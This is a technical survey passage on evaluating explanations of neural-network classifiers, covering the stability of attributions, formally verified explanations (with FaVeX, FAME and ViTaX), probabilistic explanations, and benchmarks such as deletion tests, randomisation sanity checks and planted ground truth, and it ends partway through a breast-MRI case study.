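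A ReLU unit switches between outputting zero for negative inputs and passing positive ones through unchanged, and a ReLU network contains many of these units. Sarpong and Commey explain that the network's output is made up of linear pieces, so the gradient is constant within a piece and can jump at the border to the next. Attackers can exploit these jumps to change a heat map drastically while hardly changing the prediction.

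An explanation can also be highly stable because it ignores the model. Hsieh and colleagues note that a meaningless explanation that never changes would get a perfect score. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) warns that attributions may become most stable only after a model's accuracy has collapsed to chance, so it reports accuracy alongside stability. In the experiments by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest faithfulness correlation, while integrated gradients was less stable but scored higher on faithfulness. Stability is best used to choose between explanations that have already done well on a test of faithfulness.

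Kiourti and colleagues argue that most stability tests penalize explanations for weaknesses of the model. Two images that look the same to a person can get different outputs from the classifier. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class in about half of the altered copies. They therefore compare explanations only between similar images that get the same class and nearly the same raw score. To produce these images, they train a separate small generative network for each original image. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for accurate and poorly trained networks, while an older stability measure did not.

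They also criticise Robustness-R for depending on how easy the model is to attack. This is a good reason not to compare its values between models. It matters much less when comparing explanations of the same prediction, because a more fragile model lowers the values for all of them. In the linear example, halving the total from 12 to 6 halves Robustness-S for both features and leaves their order unchanged. Kiourti and colleagues treat Robustness-R as a measure of stability, but calculating it never involves comparing two explanations. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) classes it as a measure of faithfulness, which fits the definition better.

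To address the instability of Greedy-AS, Hsieh and colleagues suggest averaging explanations over slightly different inputs or explaining a model that is harder to attack, typically one whose training included worst-case changes (adversarial training). According to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), such models often have sharper and sparser gradients. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) compared Grad-CAM heat maps before and after a PGD attack, using only three photographs. The heat map for a model trained with the paper's method stayed on a dog's torso, while the maps for two other models became more scattered.

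*SCAAT* (2023) goes further by training the model so that worst-case changes to low-scoring features have little effect on its output. This training builds the first of Hsieh and colleagues' assumptions into the model, so a high Robustness-rest afterwards is partly due to it. All of these remedies produce a different model, whose explanations do not describe the original. The benefits may not extend beyond images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that on some other kinds of data, adversarial training can make a model's behaviour harder to explain and its explanations less faithful.

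## Proving that the chosen features settle the prediction

An attack such as PGD can fail to find a change that alters the predicted class even when one exists. A verified explanation comes with a proof that, as long as the features in the relevant set keep their values, no allowed change to the other features alters the predicted class. Other names for a verified explanation are "abductive explanation" and "sufficient reason".

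"Allowed" usually means within a radius ε of the original value. A set R is then a verified explanation of the input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ when i is in R and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε when i is not in R

The proof shows that Robustness-rest is greater than ε when the size of a change is measured by the largest change to any single feature. This is a strict form of sufficiency because the proof covers every combination of values for the other features in the region, while a removal test tries only one replacement or a sample of them.

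The three-feature linear model from the worst-case tests shows how the set depends on the radius. Its total is 12, its weights are 4, 3 and 0, and changes within the radius can lower the total by at most ε times the sum of the weights of the features that vary:

| Radius ε | Smallest verified explanation |
|---|---|
| Below 1.71 | Empty |
| From 1.71 to just under 3 | {1} or {2} |
| From 3 to just under 4 | {1} |
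| 4 or more | {1, 2} |

The empty set means that the prediction survives even when every feature varies.

### Minimal and minimum sets

The set of all features is always a verified explanation, but a useless one, so researchers look for small sets. A set is minimal if dropping any one feature breaks the guarantee. It is minimum if no verified explanation has fewer features. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a classifier that has three input features. Fixing features 2 and 3 together guarantees the prediction, but fixing only one of them does not, so {2, 3} is minimal. Fixing feature 1 alone also guarantees the prediction, so {2, 3} is not minimum.

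The standard way to find a minimal set is the deletion algorithm:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Let the next feature vary, together with those already freed.
3. Ask a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, whether any allowed change alters the class.
4. If the verifier proves that none does, leave the feature free. If it finds one that does, fix the feature again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining features. The fixed ones are the explanation.

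Suppose the predicted class leads by 5, and changes within the radius can reduce the lead by up to 4 through feature 1 and by up to 2 each through features 2 and 3. If the algorithm starts with feature 1, it frees that feature and then has to fix the other two, because freeing either one as well could reduce the lead by 6. If it starts with features 2 and 3, it frees both and fixes only feature 1. Both sets of fixed features are minimal, because freeing any feature in them would allow the prediction to change, but only the second is minimum, meaning that no smaller set would work.

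The deletion algorithm makes one query per feature, while checking every subset of n features could take 2ⁿ queries. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), finding a minimum set of features for a general network is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

Answering even one question can take a lot of computation. The verifier first runs an attack. If the attack fails to change the predicted class, the verifier computes a bound on how far that class's lead could shrink. If the lead stays positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier picks a ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately, repeating the attack and the bound for each. Splitting tightens the bounds, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. If the verifier reaches its time limit before finishing, it stops without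 an answer.

### When the verifier runs out of time

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) show how these missing answers affect an explanation, using the example of a small network trained on a breast-cancer dataset with nine features. They use a radius of 0.6, which is large for inputs between 0.2 and 1, and free the features in order from 1 to 9.

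The standard procedure treats a timeout like a harmful change and fixes the feature. The revised procedure marks the feature as unknown and lets it keep varying in later questions. It labels a feature "counterfactual" if freeing it leads the verifier to an input with a different class:

| Feature | Standard procedure | Revised procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Proved safe, freed | Proved safe, freed |
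| 6 | Class change found, fixed | Class change found, counterfactual |
| 7 | Out of time, fixed | Out of time, unknown |
| 8 | Proved safe, freed | Class change found, counterfactual |
| 9 | Out of time, fixed | Class change found, counterfactual |
| Explanation | 6, 7, 9 | 6, 8, 9, plus 7 as unknown |

Features 7 and 9 are in the standard explanation only because the verifier ran out of time, and a better verifier might have freed them. The revised explanation is larger, but De Palma and colleagues consider it more informative because it puts the counterfactual features above the unknown one.

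Their example gives a reason to doubt that ranking. The standard run proved that features 1 to 5 and 8 can vary together without changing the class. The class change that the revised run found at feature 8 must therefore also alter feature 7, the only other feature free to vary. Yet they call feature 7 less important. Feature 8 also fails a condition in their formal definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to free any feature of the explanation alongside the features already proved safe.

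### From twenty activations to 230,000

The paper's algorithm, FaVeX, speeds up both procedures. It first tries to free features in large batches, halving a batch when the proof fails, and switches to one feature at a time once the proof fails for a single feature. It reuses the verifier's earlier case splits. It also starts each search for a class change from the input that has come closest to one so far, altering only the newly freed feature.

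On small networks, this made standard explanations much faster to compute without changing their size. These are averages over 100 images, where "activations" counts the ReLU units:

| Activations | Images | Radius | Pixels in explanation | One at a time | Batches only | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST digits | 0.1 | 71 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20 | Traffic signs | 0.05 | 352 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
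| 100 | MNIST digits | 0.2 | 83 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100 | Traffic signs | 0.1 | 287 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2/255 | 204 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

The largest network had about 230,000 activations. Here De Palma and colleagues averaged over only three images per dataset and allowed 60 seconds per question:

| Images | Procedure | Pixels in explanation | Counterfactual | Unknown | Time |
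|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, radius 0.25 | Standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 hours |
| MNIST, radius 0.25 | Revised | 457 | 207 | 249 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, radius 16/255 | Standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| CIFAR-10, radius 16/255 | Revised | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

Every pixel in the standard explanations was included because of a timeout. The revised procedure finds class changes because it lets the unknown pixels keep varying, which gives the attack more inputs to search. On CIFAR-10, most of the time saved comes from the new definition rather than the new algorithm, since freeing pixels one at a time under the new definition took 1.9 hours.

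These networks are also easier to verify than most. All are feedforward ReLU networks, and the largest was trained with a method designed to make such proofs possible. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that even the largest is small compared with networks in many real applications.

### Freeing many features at once

Boumazouza and colleagues reduce the computation needed by using faster, less exact bounds to show that many features can vary together without changing the prediction. Checking each feature separately would not be enough. For example, the couple's incomes are both 0.5 above the lender's threshold. With a radius of 0.6, either income can vary alone because the other still meets the threshold, but if both fall by 0.6, the lender refuses the loan.

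FAME therefore uses the bounds to calculate, for each rival class, how far it is behind the predicted class and the most that freeing each feature could narrow that gap. A batch of features is safe to free if their combined effect stays within the gap for every rival. In an example from the paper, two rivals have gaps of 10 and 20. Feature 1 could narrow them by at most 2 and 8, feature 2 by 7 and 4, and feature 3 by 3 and 3. FAME first frees feature 3, which could close at most 30% of either gap, and then feature 1, which could close at most 40%. Adding feature 2 would bring the total for the first rival to 12, which exceeds its gap of 10, so feature 2 stays fixed.

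The bounds are tighter when fewer features can vary. FAME computes them for a limited number of changes, frees a batch, and recomputes them around the features already freed. The comparison below is with VeriX+, an earlier tool that uses an exact verifier. In the last column, VeriX+ starts from FAME's result and removes any features it can still free:

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
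|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

On three of the four networks, FAME's sets were smaller than the minimal sets from VeriX+, although FAME guarantees only that no other feature can be freed using its own bounds. A minimal set, from which no single feature can be freed, can evidently be much larger than the smallest possible set. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's set was larger than VeriX+'s, contrary to the paper's claim of consistent gains. A single round of freeing had given a set of 243 pixels there, which is smaller than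 FAME's.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a residual network, a deeper design in which some connections skip layers, on CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels. The exact method ran out of time or memory. FAME's repeated rounds freed an average of 476 pixels, compared with 6 in a single round, and took about 32 minutes. The complete procedure adds a step that can only free more pixels, yet its reported average is 241. The two averages may cover different images, but both leave more than half the image in the explanation.

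*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation in another way, by merging neurons that behave similarly into a smaller network. The smaller network's range of outputs contains the original's, so a proof of sufficiency on the smaller network also holds for the original.

### Models built to make the proof easier

A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

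total = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Because the features do not interact, the worst fall in the total is the sum of the worst falls for each feature. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use a verifier to bound each feature's worst fall closely enough to rank the features by it. They then free the features with the smallest falls first, using binary search to find where to stop. This gives a minimum set, as in the example where freeing features 2 and 3 first left only feature 1.

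They compared this with the deletion algorithm on three tabular datasets, running the deletion algorithm both in column order and with the least sensitive feature first.

| Dataset | Minimum set | Deletion, column order | Deletion, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
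| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The method always gave the smallest sets on average, though the better deletion order nearly matched it on CREDIT. On HELOC, the method was the slowest of the three. Sets of four to six features are short enough to read, unlike most of the image results.

Bassan and colleagues also tested whether the proof is worth the computation it requires. They replaced each verifier question with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, which took 5 to 7 seconds per explanation. The verifier could then confirm only 31% of the sampled explanations on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC. The verifier can fail to confirm an explanation even when no class change exists, but these results are still strong evidence against trusting sampling when someone needs a guarantee.

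The drawback is that an additive model cannot represent the lender's rule that either partner's income is enough, because the effect of one income depends on the other. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* extends the approach to models with terms that combine several features, by bounding each term separately and combining the bounds in an optimisation problem.

### A guarantee about the named features

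*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that some mistakes are worse than others. Reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign is more dangerous than reading it as "no passing", even if the network is closer to making the second mistake. The paper's method, ViTaX, ranks features by the gradient of the dangerous class's score, then finds the longest run of features from the top of the ranking that can all vary within the radius without the dangerous class overtaking the original one.

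ViTaX's guarantee therefore applies when the named features vary and the others are held fixed, which is the reverse of a verified explanation. In the linear model with a radius of 1.5, the smallest verified explanation is empty, but ViTaX would name all three features. With a radius of 3.5, the smallest verified explanation is feature 1, but ViTaX would name nothing, because changing feature 1 alone can change the class.

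This makes the comparison with VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, hard to interpret. On traffic signs, ViTaX listed 31 features in 47 seconds on average, while VeriX listed 765 in 1,536 seconds. Wang and colleagues treat the shorter list as better, even though a list gets shorter when ViTaX can prove less. In a test on a smaller network, replacing the exact verifier with a looser one shortened the average list from 130 features to 111. When Wang and colleagues kept the listed features and replaced the rest with values from images of the dangerous class, the network predicted some other class in 93% of trials for VeriX and 70% for ViTaX.

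ViTaX is useful for the safety question it addresses, but it doesn't show that the named features are enough to settle the prediction. For larger networks, Wang and colleagues switched to a different verifier. The source they cite for it describes a probabilistic method, so those results are weaker evidence than a proof.

### What the radius leaves out

All of these guarantees apply only within the region. A proof for pixel changes of up to 0.05 does not cover a change of 0.06 or a shifted camera. The proof may also have to cover inputs in the region that never occur, which can enlarge the explanation.

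One response is to drop the radius and let each free feature take any value in its full range, as *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) does. The guarantee then covers every input that shares the fixed values, but some of these inputs combine values in impossible ways. The explanation also usually gets larger.

Another reply is that the radius is part of the question. Wang and colleagues describe it as a zoom lens, but concede that users need expert knowledge to choose the radius. Boumazouza and colleagues present verified explanations as a way to understand why a prediction is or is not robust. That narrower purpose fits the mathematics better, because an explanation identifies the features that must stay fixed to protect the prediction, which may not be the ones that contributed most to it. In the linear model, for example, feature 2 contributes more than feature 1,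 yet at a radius of 3.5 the smallest explanation is feature 1.

### Several valid answers

For the couple's loan, at a radius of 0.6, either income alone is a minimum explanation. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* treats having several explanations as informative, since each shows a different aspect of the input that is enough for the same output. This is a good argument if the reader sees all of them, but if only one is shown, whoever produces it can choose which. A lender could choose a set of features that leaves out a protected characteristic, even if an equally valid set includes it.

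The order in which the algorithm frees the features determines this choice, often without anyone noticing. On the traffic-sign network with 20 activations, De Palma and colleagues' explanations averaged 737 pixels with VeriX's order and 352 with their own, which starts with the features whose changes threaten the predicted class least. Boumazouza and colleagues object that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. FAME instead chooses batches of features by cost, although it still goes through the leftover features one by one. For additive models, the sorting step ensures that the set has the minimum size, but ties can still leave several such sets.

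### Shorter explanations that usually hold

A reader learns little from an explanation that includes 457 of a digit's 784 pixels. Separating out the 207 counterfactual pixels helps, and in some of De Palma and colleagues' pictures these pixels suggest how one digit could turn into another. But fixing the counterfactual pixels alone does not guarantee the prediction.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, point to psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and handle only four or five interacting ones. They favour a guarantee that holds with high probability: choose at most k features so as to minimise

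P(f(z) ≠ f(x), given that z matches x on the chosen features)

where z is a random input from a stated distribution. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which the class must stay the same with probability at least δ. Setting δ = 1 gives back the exact guarantee. Anchors, described earlier, looks for sets of this kind by sampling.

In an illustration by Koriche and colleagues, an exact explanation of a loan approval needs six conditions, covering account age, citizenship, income, debt-to-income ratio, credit history and employment. An explanation with only the income and debt-to-income conditions has an error of 2%, meaning that 2% of random applicants who meet both get a different decision.

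Relaxing the problem makes the explanations easier to read, but the problem is no easier to solve. Finding the best set for a neural network is NP^PP-hard, which is beyond current exact solvers. Koriche and colleagues instead fit a linear model with at most k non-zero weights that reproduces the original model's output exactly at x. In a second example, the linear model splits an interest rate of 8% into −3 percentage points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history, which also shows the direction and size of each effect.

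They prove that the error of such an explanation is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the linear model's average squared error, suitably scaled. A larger σ keeps the random inputs closer to x. With five features (k = 5), the factor is 32 at σ = 0, where every combination of features is equally likely, and about 1.3 at σ = 3, where each feature differs from x about 5% of the time. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for inputs close to the one being explained.

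An explanation with a small average error can also be wrong for every member of a subgroup. Suppose that 2% of the applicants who match on income and debt ratio are not citizens, and that the lender's model refuses all of them and approves the rest. The two-condition explanation would have an error of only 2%, but it would omit citizenship, which the exact explanation would have to include because it decides every refusal in the group.

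## Comparing explanations of image classifiers

Formal proofs are infeasible for most image classifiers in use, so a developer choosing between Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and a dozen alternatives has to compare them by experiment. These experiments keep the model and photographs fixed and change only the attribution method. Several decisions made before scoring can determine which method scores best.

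### Setting up the comparison

All the methods in a comparison must explain the same output. A map for "husky" may mark fur that would also count towards other breeds, while a map of what favours "husky" over "Shih-tzu" should leave out shared features. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate questions and adds a third about the whole group, "why a dog?" Most comparisons explain the predicted class. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) instead explains the correct class if the model gives it a probability above 0.05, and the predicted class otherwise. Under this rule, some maps explain a class the model did not choose.

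Some methods produce nearly the same map whichever class they explain. *CASE* (2025) checks for this by computing one map for the model's most likely class and another for its second most likely, then counting the top pixels they share. A large overlap suggests the method has this problem, though similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, may share most of their evidence.

The next decision is whether to compare maps by pixel, patch or region. Grad-CAM often starts from a 7 × 7 grid, so each value covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph, while the gradient scores every pixel separately. Deleting the top 5% of pixels then removes a few solid blocks for Grad-CAM and scattered dots for the gradient. Averaging every map over the same patches removes this difference, but the patches must be small enough for the target. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion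 CAM*, point out that a map cannot show detail finer than one cell of the layer it comes from. One cell of a 7 × 7 grid is 2% of the image, and a brain tumour may cover only a few percent. In their experiments, combining layers of different resolutions added 21 percentage points to the pointing-game score for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest.

A comparison also needs a rule for handling negative scores. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), which compares 13 methods on eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, takes the absolute value of every map. This puts all the maps on one scale, but it makes evidence against the class look the same as evidence for it.

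A comparison also needs maps made without using the model. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses three to test explanations of a detector for AI-generated product photographs: random noise, a blob in the centre of the image, and an edge map, which marks sharp changes in brightness. Photographers tend to centre their subjects and objects have outlines, so the last two can look like good explanations. In the deletion test, a method counts as working only if removing the regions it marks lowers the detector's output more than removing random regions does, and the 95% interval for the difference lies above zero.

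They compute that difference for each image before averaging, so images on which every method does well don't obscure differences between the methods. They also found that related images can make intervals too narrow. Their 368 edited photographs came from only 217 scenes, and resampling whole scenes instead of single images widened the intervals by 4.8% to 63.7%.

Evaluations should also report failed maps. RISE got the highest pointing-game score in the study, 0.800, but that score covers only the 5 of 200 images on which it assigned positive scores. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* avoids such mismatches by scoring all methods on the images they have in common. This makes the comparison fair but hides how often a method fails, so the number of dropped images should be reported beside the score.

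### What insertion and deletion can miss

Insertion and deletion are the natural starting point because they test the model's response directly. Their main weakness is that the results depend on the reference value used to replace removed pixels. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the average colour and says this avoids unusual inputs, although Hooker and colleagues had found that ResNet-50 was almost always wrong when 90% of the pixels had that colour. On one of Kuturin and colleagues' detectors, switching from blur to the average colour turned the advantage of a whole family of methods into a disadvantage.

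Some variants that need less computation have a worse fault, which is that uninformative maps can score well on them. Average Drop multiplies the image by the heat map, so that low-scoring areas go dark, and measures how much confidence the model loses. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tested a map that was 0.5 everywhere except for two pixels, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. The map scored about as well as real attribution methods on Average Drop and on ADCC, a composite that also rewards small maps and maps that stay similar when recomputed on the masked image. It scored poorly on ROAD, which depends on how a map ranks the pixels, because this map gives almost all of them the same value. According to the review *Explainable artificial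 intelligence (XAI)* (2025), another deliberately wrong map, Fake-CAM, outperformed leading methods on existing metrics.

### Randomising the model's weights

Hsieh and colleagues checked whether explanations changed after they randomised a network's last layer. The full version of this test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), continues through the whole network:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
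2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random values and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards, layer by layer, until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original. It should change substantially.

Another version randomises one layer at a time. A third, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, trains a network on shuffled labels and checks that its maps differ from those of one trained on the correct labels. In the best-known result, guided backpropagation failed the weight-randomisation test.

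*FedXCrop* (2026) shows how someone can use the test, on a classifier of leaf diseases and 40 photographs of apple leaves. These are rank correlations with the original map:

| Randomised part | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad's map pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM's, but *FedXCrop* warns that this may reflect the structure of the image more than what the classifier had learned. SmoothGrad's map barely depends on the layers that classify the disease.

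Researchers disagree about whether the randomization test can also rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) start from conflicting results in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Guided backpropagation does worse on the test than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, but it clearly beats both when the experimenters replace image regions with a blurred copy and record the model's response.

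They give two reasons. One is that noise passes. A common similarity measure, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which the test counts as success. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so they get good scores partly for being noisy.

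The other reason is that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the later layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, no weights in the later layers can make the lake affect the class scores, so it should stay dark in both maps. Residual networks such as ResNet also copy signals past the randomised layers. Binder and colleagues found that a ResNet-34's class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated.

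The result also depends on how the experimenter compares the maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, which alone would suggest that the method clearly fails, but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Two smooth maps with no negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of which areas they highlight. Binder and colleagues cite a similar reversal for integrated gradients, which passes the test only when experimenters keep the signs of its scores. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the test without SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections.

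Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, because its maps marked the right object for the trained network and looked different for a random network. When an image shows a single object on a plain background, a map of the outlines can match a map of the evidence, so a method may seem to fail because there is nothing else to mark.

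The test is therefore useful for screening out methods whose top patches stay the same when the entire network is random. Among the remaining methods, the one whose top patches change most is not necessarily the best.

### Overlap with boxes and masks

Localisation measures compare a heat map with an area that people have marked, either a box around the object or a mask that follows its outline. Besides the pointing game, which looks only at the highest-scoring pixel, two are common:

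- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both the relevant set and the area, divided by the number in either.
- The energy-based pointing game is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the area.

None of them consults the model. Suppose a photograph of a husky has 100 patches, the dog covers 30 of them, and the classifier relies on 20 patches of snow:

| Relevant set of 20 patches | Patches on the dog | IoU with the dog |
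|---|---|---|
| The snow that the classifier uses | 0 | 0 |
| Random patches | 6 on average | about 0.14 |
| Patches on the dog | 20 | 0.67 |

When a model relies on evidence outside the annotated region, the correct explanation scores worse on overlap than a random one. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that annotations record where the target is, while the model's evidence "need not coincide with the annotated region". Overlap tests faithfulness only when there is separate evidence that the model uses the object; otherwise it measures plausibility.

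Even then, a high score can be easy to get. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and a random pixel fell inside the box 61% of the time. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three of the eight networks. When they switched to exact outlines, which covered 18% of the image, only 51% to 60% of Grad-CAM's attribution on those three networks fell on the object. No method they scored this way placed more than 60% of its attribution on the object for any network.

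Kuturin and colleagues' controls show the same weakness. The researchers measured how much each map overlapped with the part of a photograph that an editing tool had been asked to change. The edge map scored 0.650 in the pointing game, higher than every attribution method that had produced a usable map for all 200 images, yet it had no clear advantage over random regions in the deletion test. By contrast, one of the researchers' own methods passed the deletion test but overlapped with the edited areas less than random noise did.

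IoU also needs a cut-off to turn scores into a relevant set, while the energy-based measure uses the scores as they are. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compared thresholded and unthresholded versions of the same measures by ranking several candidate ground truths with each. The average correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.67 on two-dimensional synthetic images. On the medical dataset MosMed it was negative, and the top-ranked candidate changed in 75% of cases.

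### Planted ground truth

Researchers can build images so they know in advance where the evidence is. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) describes several designs. One pastes objects onto scenes and gives each picture two labels, so an attribution map for the object label should mark a different area from a map for the scene label. Another joins pictures of several classes into a mosaic and checks whether the map concentrates on the tiles of the class being explained. FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds, lets the experimenter remove a beak or a wing without leaving a blacked-out patch.

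Domeniconi and colleagues tested metrics for evaluating attribution maps by using images with planted shapes. They placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from *Where's Waldo?* All six classes had the same range of backgrounds, so the background could not help to identify the shape. They trained four networks to about 99% accuracy and applied ten attribution methods to them. They measured how similar each map was to the true shape, then checked which metrics, calculated without knowledge of the shape, agreed with that similarity. They repeated the check on FunnyBirds.

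Average Drop agreed least with the ground truth on both datasets. ARCC, which Domeniconi and colleagues had devised by replacing Average Drop with ROAD in the ADCC composite, agreed most on the shapes dataset. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD were statistically indistinguishable. The evidence against Average Drop is strong, since it also fails on nearly uniform maps. The case for ARCC over ROAD is weaker, because it rests on one dataset from the group that devised ARCC.

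A network may also use only part of the true shape as evidence. If it tells a square from a circle by the corners, a map that marks only the corners is correct but loses points for leaving out the sides. The background can also affect a single prediction. For example, a round hat in a crowd could lower the score for "triangle" even though hats are equally common in every class.

*ShapBPT* (2026) removes this doubt by replacing the network with a formula that returns the fraction of the object's pixels still visible, so every object pixel matters equally and nothing else matters. But the formula has no convolutional layers, so it cannot be used to test Grad-CAM, and it is much simpler than any classifier people need to explain. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, keep the network and instead balance the data so that every combination of foreground, colour and textured background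 appears equally often.

For FunnyBirds and their own extension of it, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of each part of the bird by leave-one-out, removing whole parts instead of pixels. This is an improvement because it describes the trained model and not just the data, but it still has the usual fault of missing redundant features. If either the beak or the wing is enough to identify a bird, both get zero, and a Shapley explanation that divides the importance between them scores worse. Removing parts cleanly avoids the need to choose a reference value, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about what importance means.

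Tests with implanted shortcuts are closer to the failures that developers worry about. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a classifier on pictures in which a white square in the corner means "automobile". On images with the square, the highest point of the attribution map fell on it 96% of the time for the plain gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the highest point was still in that corner 56% of the time for the gradient and 92% for Grad-CAM. The textbook takes this as a reason to trust Grad-CAM more. Grad-CAM may highlight the empty corner because the missing square is evidence against "automobile", but a method that favoured that corner for any other reason would get the same result. Running both methods on a network trained without the square can distinguish these two possibilities.

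A classifier can also rely on a shortcut only partly. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, varying the share of training images that carried a watermark. At a share of 25%, the watermark's average rank in the attributions was about 2.3 among 12 kinds of image region, although accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between images with and without it. At the largest share, the classifier relied on the watermark alone and the difference was 50 points, but the average rank improved only to 1.5. The attributions therefore revealed the shortcut at the 25% share, but the rank was a poor measure of how much the classifier depended on it.

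Planted features are often easy to see, which can make attribution methods look better than they are. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that these methods tend to mark whatever stands out, whether or not it is informative, and that for this reason artificial lesions added to medical scans may inflate scores. A good design therefore includes an equally visible feature that carries no information about the class, and counts marking it as an error.

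### A case study on breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, published in September 2026, shows how much the details of a removal test can matter on a medical task. It uses 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The scans are split by patient, with 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The classifier is a vision transformer that processes each three-dimensional scan slice by slice and then combines the slices.

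The study compares seven attribution methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use only the transformer's attention weights, which record how strongly each patch draws on the others. These two methods are class-agnostic, meaning they give the same map for every diagnosis. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout, GMAR, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also use the gradient for a particular class, so their maps for "malignant" and "benign" differ.

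For the deletion test, the experimenters removed patches in steps of 5%, with four replacement strategies. Black and white were values far outside the range of the real scans. The third strategy used the lowest intensity in each scan, and the fourth, attention masking, made the transformer ignore the patch altogether. These are the areas under the deletion curve for the class-specific methods (low is good):

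| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

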